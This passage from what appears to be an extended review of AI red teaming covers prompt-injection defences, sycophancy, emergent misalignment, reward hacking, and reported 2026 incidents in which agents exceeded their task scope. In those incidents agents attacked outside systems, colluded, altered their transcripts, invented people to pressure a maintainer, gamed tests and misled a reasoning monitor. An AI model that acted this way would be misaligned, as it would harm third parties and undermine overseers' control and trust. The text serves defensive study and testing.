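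Many of the successful texts presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the user's request made little difference. A detector couldn't catch such texts without also blocking many harmless ones, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. MELON assumes that an injected instruction will trigger the same tool call in the real run and the check run. Attackers who knew this could write text that asked for the harmful action in the real run and an innocent summary in the check run.

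Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when they were attacking detectors, a confidence score after every attempt, because they were testing whether each defence could fail rather than how hard it was to break. A stranger who sends a single email gets no such feedback and may have only one chance, but many attackers could practise first on their own account with the same product. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, which might reveal someone still refining an attack. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks, but don't accept that they make a system safe.

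When people and the search program attacked the same subset of cases, the people collectively succeeded in every case and the program in 69%. Nasr and colleagues therefore concluded in 2025 that companies still needed human red teams. GPT-Red's results suggest that automated attackers have improved since then, at least when a company trains one for the purpose.

### Training models to rank instructions

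Developers can also train a model to rank its sources of instructions. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools should have no authority of its own. When instructions conflict, training rewards the model for following the higher-ranking source. The model still needs to follow some instructions in tool results. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to install a program usually wants it to follow the installation guide. The model must therefore judge which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers can exploit that judgement by making their instructions look helpful.

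Training on a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as testing on one. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classification, adversarial training produced meaningful robustness only when it kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6, rewarding GPT-Red for finding prompts that made other models violate higher-priority instructions, then using those prompts to improve GPT-5.6's defences. TechRepublic reports that attacks imitating a model's reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

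This is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it in its own tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5. The two comparisons use different baseline models, so they don't contradict each other, but the training may have helped mostly against the kinds of attack that GPT-Red produces.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and build the system so that this does little harm. David C favours safeguards in ordinary software, which can forbid an action regardless of what the model outputs. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the email assistant could not reply on the customer's behalf after reading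 the landlord's message, because the landlord has no right to send emails in her name.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed a more flexible design called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. In the landlord example, the program would find the latest message, summarise it and show the result. A second model reads the message and writes the summary, but it has no tools. The program has no step for sending a reply, and the planted line can't add one. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can stop a bank statement from going to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

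Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe several designs for different situations. In one of the strictest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. An assistant built this way could open the right settings page for a customer but couldn't summarise anything. Less restrictive designs allow more tasks but give an attacker more opportunities.

These designs don't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording alone can't get an injection past them. But they make the assistant less useful when the right action depends on what the untrusted text contains. If the customer asks the assistant to do whatever her landlord's email requires, nobody can write the program before the email has been read. The system must then refuse, ask her to approve each step, or let the email influence its actions. Approval helps only if she checks what she is approving,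 and she may start clicking without reading if the requests are frequent.

Separating the text from the tools also leaves the answer itself open to manipulation. The planted line could still make the second model write that the rent is going down, and the customer might then sign the form herself. Rules about untrusted text also don't help when an agent takes a harmful action that nobody planted.

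## Harmful behaviour without an attacker

Some models cause harm that no attacker requested and no developer intended, sometimes because the training reward only approximates what the developer wants. Red teams look for such behaviour because users can run into it by accident, and because a filter for malicious requests won't catch it when the request is innocent.

### Approval as a reward

Sycophancy is a tendency to please users at the expense of accurate answers or sound advice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed the release of a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to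 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. To see how an extra signal can change a model's behaviour, suppose a developer combines a main reward $r_m$ with a user-approval reward $r_u$:

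$$R = (1-w)\,r_m + w\,r_u$$

where $w$ is the weight on approval. Say an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, so training favours flattery even though the main reward still prefers honesty.

OpenAI's early explanation was similar. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down from a user usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

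OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this trial had the same weakness as the new reward because both relied on users' approval as a sign of quality. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

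OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a release. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, so a sycophancy test that uses only one style of phrasing may give misleading results.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to prompts that had nothing to do with the code.

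Other narrow datasets have the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations produced misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals a model learned in safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some of these models had no such training.

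Unlike a jailbroken model, a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. The problem shows up in its answers to open-ended questions, for example about power or society. A company that fine-tunes a model could therefore miss the change if it checks only whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The change inside the model can be very simple. One experiment left the original weights alone and trained a small addition called a rank-1 adapter. If $W$ is a matrix of weights and $x$ is the activation that enters it, the adapter changes the output to

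$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned lists of numbers. The addition always points in the direction $b$, and $a$ determines how strongly it applies to each input. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, $a$ and $b$ contain 8,192 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. So small an addition could hardly teach a model how to be malicious on many subjects, which suggests that the model already had the behaviour and the training made it more likely.

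The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and that narrow fine-tuning makes a malicious one more prominent. A rough calculation shows how a narrow habit could have such a broad effect. Suppose a model initially gives a malicious character odds of 1 to 999, and that each insecure piece of code is twice as likely to come from that character as from an honest one. After $n$ examples, the odds are

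$$\frac{1}{999} \times 2^n$$

Ten examples raise the odds to about even. Training raises the probability of whatever would make the examples likely, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation. A character also affects answers about many subjects, unlike a habit of writing bad code, which affects only code.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a large collection. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several associated with misaligned characters. The one they call the toxic persona feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it.

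Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened individual features in normal models, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering the features of misaligned models brought their rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. These results are good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour.

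The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Showing that these stories created the features would require a more direct experiment, such as training a model without the stories.

A model with emergent misalignment may also answer one question badly and another normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its activations before the narrow training. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Repair seems easier than prevention, since Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, but a developer has to notice the problem first.

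### Rewarded cheating

Training can produce a similar result without bad data through reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, a model has to write an arithmetic expression, and a separate file tests the answer. The model can solve the problem or change the test so that it passes. If honest attempts at a hard problem succeed 5% of the time and a changed test always passes, cheating earns the reward 20 times as often, and it is the only way to earn the reward when the problem is impossible.

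Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking could lead to other kinds of misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in later experiments, where misalignment rose clearly when models began to cheat on their training tasks, but not in models that never learned to cheat.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, where the training prompt presents the cheat as acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. This result fits the explanation based on characters. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so the training is less likely to make it imitate a dishonest character.

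In the same study, researchers tried to get this benefit by training a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this idea when questioned, even under adversarial prompting and in debate, and it described its own cheating more favourably. But the documents didn't stop the misalignment from spreading, which suggests that a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor predictor of how cheating will affect it.

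A drawback of inoculation is that the model does learn to cheat. *Countdown-Code* added a hint about the loophole to the training prompts of two small Qwen models, which then cheated nearly 100% of the time but almost stopped when the hint was removed. A user whose request accidentally resembled the hint might bring the cheating back, much as a trigger activates a backdoor.

Cheating is common in finished models too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden piece of data, every model sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).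 More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

### Invented scenarios and their critics

Before there were serious incidents to study, researchers invented situations in which an agent might do harm. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models a lot of autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested were sometimes willing to take harmful actions such as blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, their actions could have led to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

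Critics can object that these scenarios are contrived. The experimenter decides which facts the model learns and which actions it can take, and may leave a harmful action as the obvious next step. A model trained on many stories may then simply be continuing the story. Even if it isn't, we can't infer from the result how often an agent would behave this way in an ordinary office.

The objection is right about frequency. But crash tests are contrived too, and engineers still use them to learn what happens in rare accidents. If millions of people use agents, some agents will face strange situations that no experimenter designed. A test like Anthropic's can show that a model's training doesn't reliably prevent harm in such a situation, provided the model would act the same way outside the test. Several incidents on the real internet in 2026 gave some evidence about this.

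### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a known software flaw. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

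Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They quickly found a way to produce the correct answers anyway, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get around this check. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

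Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. The agents had also altered parts of the record, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the report notes any other important removals.

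AISI had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

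Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't give reliable rates, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. The other five models did nothing unsanctioned, but they had only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would have about a 39% chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

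The instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some that were off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error made the task look impossible unless the agents went beyond its limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

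AISI then built a simulation to test newer models for the same behaviour, again with the cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, other models simulated the results of every tool call, so the agents couldn't reach any real network. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally when AISI explicitly stated that only the listed local systems were in scope.

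Astra behaved better than the older models in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking and they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, whereas a person might have said no. Socket also reports that Astra received fewer flags for misalignment overall, although more for searching for credentials. A high rate in one difficult scenario therefore doesn't mean Astra is generally worse than its predecessor.

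The table compares the settings, including four incidents in Anthropic's own tests.

| Tests | Where the agents acted | Limits in their instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Real systems, despite plans to isolate the agents | The agents recognised the attack as out of scope | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| AISI, July 2026 | Real internet, open on purpose | Target networks named, but no rules for internet use | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
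| Anthropic, from January 2026 | Real internet, open by mistake | Told they had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope | Unauthorised access to outside systems in 7 runs |
| AISI, September 2026 | Simulation | Tested with and without explicit limits | Complete attacks by Astra in 29.2% of runs |

All four incidents involved cybersecurity tests, so the agents were supposed to attack something, and in most cases the task was very hard or impossible. The results don't show how often an agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets would behave similarly. The incidents also differ from the blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. In AISI's and Anthropic's accounts, the agents kept working on their assigned task and used harmful means to complete it.

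### Honest mistake or biased reasoning

If an agent attacks a real company because it has good reason to think the company is part of a simulation, it has made a mistake. Anthropic first described its own incidents roughly this way, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September 2026, after investigating more closely, Anthropic withdrew that account and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

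The investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. When the investigators showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding events, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

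Other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often in replays with signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most replays.

AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays of that incident, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A confusing test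 can't be the only cause if models behave so differently in the same situation.

Nobody has traced the behaviour to a particular part of training. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but these examples didn't become more common as training progressed. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced such misconduct.

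### How auditors search without a known attack

A jailbreak tester can judge success by whether the model answers a forbidden question. An auditor looking for behaviour that nobody requested has to create situations in which it might appear. Creating them by hand is slow, so auditors increasingly use other models to create them, through tools such as Anthropic's open-source Petri.

With such a tool, a person describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an agent that discovers an error in its own earlier work. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the results of the agent's tool calls and adapts to what the agent does. A separate model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sabotage or other misconduct. The tool can run hundreds of these conversations, and people read the most worrying ones.

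People still have to read the conversations because even a good automated judge produces many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contains real misconduct and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about ten of every eleven flagged conversations will be harmless. A judge can also miss misconduct. AISI used a model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower limits.

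Testers can't rely on a model to report its own misbehaviour. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that checked models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true.

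Auditors can also search records of what models have already done. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set that search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, but it has since added one. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI's simulation for Astra also drew on past incidents, and the institute acknowledges that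 auditors still lack a good way to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

### When a model recognises the test

An audit is most informative when the model behaves as it would in real use. Suppose a model treats a fraction $r$ of test conversations as tests and misbehaves in a share $m_T$ of those. In the others, it misbehaves in a share $m_R$. The auditor observes

$$m_{\text{observed}} = r\,m_T + (1-r)\,m_R$$

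but wants to know $m_R$. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in them, a real rate of 10% looks like 2%.

Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. If it misbehaves 30% of the time when it treats the targets as imaginary and 5% when it treats them as real, the same 80% recognition rate produces an observed misbehaviour rate of 25%. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation. For the same reason, AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results for Astra. An auditor who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether to correct the observed rate upwards or downwards.

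More realistic tests help, but small details can still reveal that they are tests. Some tests ask a model to continue partly finished work, and if the model can tell that it didn't write the earlier part, it may realise that the situation is a test. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes how AISI examined this problem. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and the other models in 0–4%. In most of the Mythos Preview cases, its reasoning didn't match what it did. The real rates could be higher if the models recognised the test.

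Developers also measure how often models write about being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI counts metagaming as "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of a test result. The distinction is useful because a model can notice a test and still behave normally. But OpenAI can count only what appears in the written reasoning, and models don't write down everything that affects their actions.

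### Whether "vulnerability" is the right word

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit. Sycophancy fits this definition poorly because it harms people who are using the product normally. "Vulnerability" also implies a flaw that a developer can fix. Anthropic says that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned, and the open connection was a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. Closing it doesn't change the model's readiness to attack strangers, which could cause harm again wherever an agent needs internet access.

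However, an attacker can exploit these behaviours. A fraudster could use a sycophantic assistant's tendency to agree, and someone who wants a company attacked might only have to give a persistent agent a task that is hard to complete without attacking it. One system's unrequested behaviour can also be an attack on another. In AISI's incident, an agent planted prompt injections for other people's coding assistants to find, and their owners would have needed the same defences as against a human attacker.

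Words that imply human motives cause a different problem because they may misdescribe why a model acted. In 2025, Anthropic attributed blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning", but the later incidents showed how hard it is to infer a model's reasons from what it writes. AISI calls out-of-scope shortcuts "cheating" but says this doesn't necessarily mean the model intended to deceive anyone.

Harmful behaviour that occurs without an attacker is probably better called a "flaw", with "vulnerability" kept for weaknesses an attacker can use. A red team that looks only for vulnerabilities may stop once it has tried every attack it can think of. It would have no reason to test how an agent handles an impossible task or what a chatbot says about a bad business plan.

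## How red teams organise their tests

Nobody can test an AI product for everything, so a red team has to decide in advance which harms to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with a possible harm, then asking how an attacker or an ordinary user might cause it. They think this is more likely to uncover real risks than starting with a list of attacks. The team then decides whom to imitate and what access that person would have. It attacks the system, judges and reports the results, and tests again after the developers make changes.

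### From a harm to a plan

Microsoft's red team describes each finding in five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's steps, the weakness and the impact. For example, a landlord might hide instructions in a message to a tenant. The system is the tenant's email assistant, the actor is the landlord, and his steps are hiding the text and sending the message. The weakness is the model's difficulty in separating instructions from data, and the impact is a reply the tenant never approved. The actor doesn't have to be hostile. Microsoft's testers have also played users who had lost a loved one or wanted mental health advice.

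The same model may need different tests in different products, since a mistake in a patient's medical summary matters more than one in a short story. Tests also depend on the model's abilities, so a team can skip encoded requests if the model is too small to read them. Deciding which languages to skip is harder. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, and their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft's team didn't know whether this would hold for languages with less training text.

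Red teams sometimes don't know in advance what harm they are looking for. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares red teaming to looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". A test plan should therefore leave some time for open exploration. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues published a bank of questions to help teams make such planning choices.

Access determines which attacks a team can try. With only a chat window, a tester can attempt jailbreaks by hand. An API, which lets developers send requests from their own programs, allows thousands of automated attempts. With fine-tuning access, a team can check how easily further training removes the model's refusals, and with the weights it can measure memorisation directly. In its final test, a team that imitates a stranger should reach the email assistant only by email. Earlier on, testers can save time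 by seeing the developer's instructions, which a patient attacker might work out anyway.

The team must also choose whether to test the bare model or the product built on it, which can have internal functions and user data that the bare model lacks. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions, then used another to make the model write a script that would run them. Running the script gave the testers private user data.

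### Three maps of the same ground

Red teams can use public frameworks to find gaps in their test plans. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks ten risks to applications built on language models, and released the latest edition in August (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power to act than its task requires. The list also includes poisoning, misinformation and uncontrolled use of computing resources.

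Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to ReversingLabs. Cyber Security News reports that votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and incidents for 25%. Under a weighted average, a risk that scored 0.9 on votes and 0.2 on incidents would rank above one that scored 0.6 and 1.0, by 0.725 to 0.70, even though the second had far more recorded incidents.

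Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place in the OWASP LLM Top 10 despite relatively few recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, OWASP attributes the gap mainly to a "defense effect". Good defences could keep the count low, but so could a lack of attacks, or victims who never notice them. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what practitioners fear than of what happens most often.

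NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks rather than ranking risks. It considers the life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a presentation, Vassilev lists four goals: disrupting access to a model, making its output wrong, learning private information, and misusing the model by getting around its owner's restrictions. According to the OECD, the taxonomy also pairs each kind of attack with possible defences and their limitations.

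ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, breaks an attack into steps and groups techniques by tactic, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a label that shows how strong the evidence for each technique is, with "feasible" meaning that it has worked in research settings. The catalogue grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find techniques that attackers especially rely on, since blocking one might stop several attacks. MITRE has also written code that turns some ATLAS entries into tests, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

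The frameworks differ in how they classify jailbreaks. OWASP puts them under prompt injection, according to TechFeed, while ATLAS has separate entries for the two. NIST treats misuse as a goal and direct prompt injection as a kind of attack, so a single jailbreak can involve both. Even one team may use the labels inconsistently. Microsoft's testers got forbidden content from a model by writing their instructions on an image, and classified this as prompt injection. They classified their automated scam caller as a jailbreak, although in both cases a user had got past the model's safety training.

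NIST and ATLAS also assume an attacker, so a team that used only those two would have no category for a sycophantic chatbot. OWASP's entries on misinformation and excessive agency cover some harms that involve no attacker. OWASP now links its entries to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of conventional software weaknesses, which makes them easier to use together. A team that compares its findings with someone else's should still check what each label includes.

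### A plan for the email assistant

Suppose a company has fine-tuned another developer's model on its own support emails and built an assistant that can search a customer's mailbox and send replies. Its red-teaming plan might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Vulnerability class | Tester's access | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Can send the customer an email | Plant 30 different instructions to reply or forward mail, and run each 10 times | No email leaves without the customer's approval |
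| Jailbreak | Customer's chat box | Make 50 requests for help with fraud or harassment, using known methods and long conversations | No usable help with any of them, and normal answers to at least 98% of 200 similar but harmless requests |
| Conventional security flaw | Two customer accounts | Try to read one customer's mail from the other's account, with and without the model | The mail server rejects every attempt |
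| Memorised data | API access to the fine-tuned model | Supply the openings of 500 training emails and 500 comparable unseen ones | Private details appear no more often for the training emails |
| Weakened refusals | API access to the model before and after fine-tuning | Send both versions the same 300 harmful requests | The fine-tuned version complies with no more of them |
| Poisoned training data | Fine-tuning files and records of their origin | Trace every file, and plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy | Every file has a known source, and the company's checks find the planted backdoor |
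| Harm without an attacker | Ordinary customer account | Request summaries of 500 emails with amounts and deadlines, and set 50 tasks that the assistant's permissions don't allow it to finish | At least 99% of summaries get every amount and date right, and the assistant reports every impossible task instead of working around its limits |

The company should set the criteria before testing, or it may be tempted to lower them after a disappointing result. It should also decide what a pass would prove. The mail server's check is the strongest because ordinary software enforces it whatever the model outputs. The injection test is weaker. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent runs, and repeating the same 30 messages reveals little about how the system would handle a new one. The backdoor test is weaker still, since checks that find the company's own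 backdoor may miss an attacker's.

### Crowds and experts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic asked 324 US crowdworkers to make an assistant behave badly in conversation. The researchers didn't define "harmful", so the testers had to judge for themselves what counted. Each conversation used one of four types of model, in one of three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and the testers didn't know which one they were testing.

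At every turn, the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. If a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, a pair contains at least one $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the time. Showing two replies speeds up the search but makes the model look worse than it would to a user who sees one.

Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend. The hardest type to attack chose the least harmful of 16 possible replies, though these replies were often evasive. Earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it much safer, but crowdworkers found the prompted models about as easy to attack as the plain ones, which shows the value of using people.

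About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so counting the testers overestimates how many different approaches a crowd tries.

The 2023 DEF CON contest drew a larger crowd for a shorter time. Its 2,244 participants each had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges and 17,469 conversations. Participants spent 2,350 of these trying to get a hidden credit card number and only 191 looking for answers that treated minority and majority groups inconsistently. They submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

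AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser's account, recommends limiting the number of turns in easier challenges so that participants try more varied approaches. The task changed at the next year's event, where participants all tested one model and practised reporting its flaws, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). A prizewinner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants had to find problems missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model should do. This is closer to professional work, where a single odd reply matters less than evidence that the developer has misdescribed the model.

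Experts find failures that a crowd might not recognise. A member of the public can see that a reply is insulting, but may not know whether instructions for a chemical process would work. In several operations, Microsoft's team needed specialists to assess content that neither its own members nor a language model could judge. Experts are scarce, though, and may overlook the confused or careless things that ordinary users do.

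Some of the most skilled early testers had no formal role in security. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in late 2022 and early 2023, including an artist, a penetration tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Many enjoyed the challenge or were curious, and some also wanted to reduce harm. They borrowed from one another's prompts and often worked by intuition, and one compared the process to "hacking at something with a machete".

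Inie and colleagues define red teaming as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits that depends on a community and on a willingness to experiment without a full explanation. The definition fits their interviewees, whom they recruited mainly from people who discussed jailbreaks openly online. It excludes automated testing and is a poorer fit for companies that follow a written plan, but it may explain why crowds and hobbyists find attacks that a plan would miss.

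### Attacker models and scanners

Automated red teaming began to replace some of this manual work in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions, sent them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to find offensive replies. The attacker model wrote 500,000 questions without any examples to work from, and 18,444 of them (about 3.7%) led to offensive replies.

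The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for questions that produced offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but it kept reusing one successful theme, so 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved more variety but lowered the success rate. With a moderately strong penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier study.

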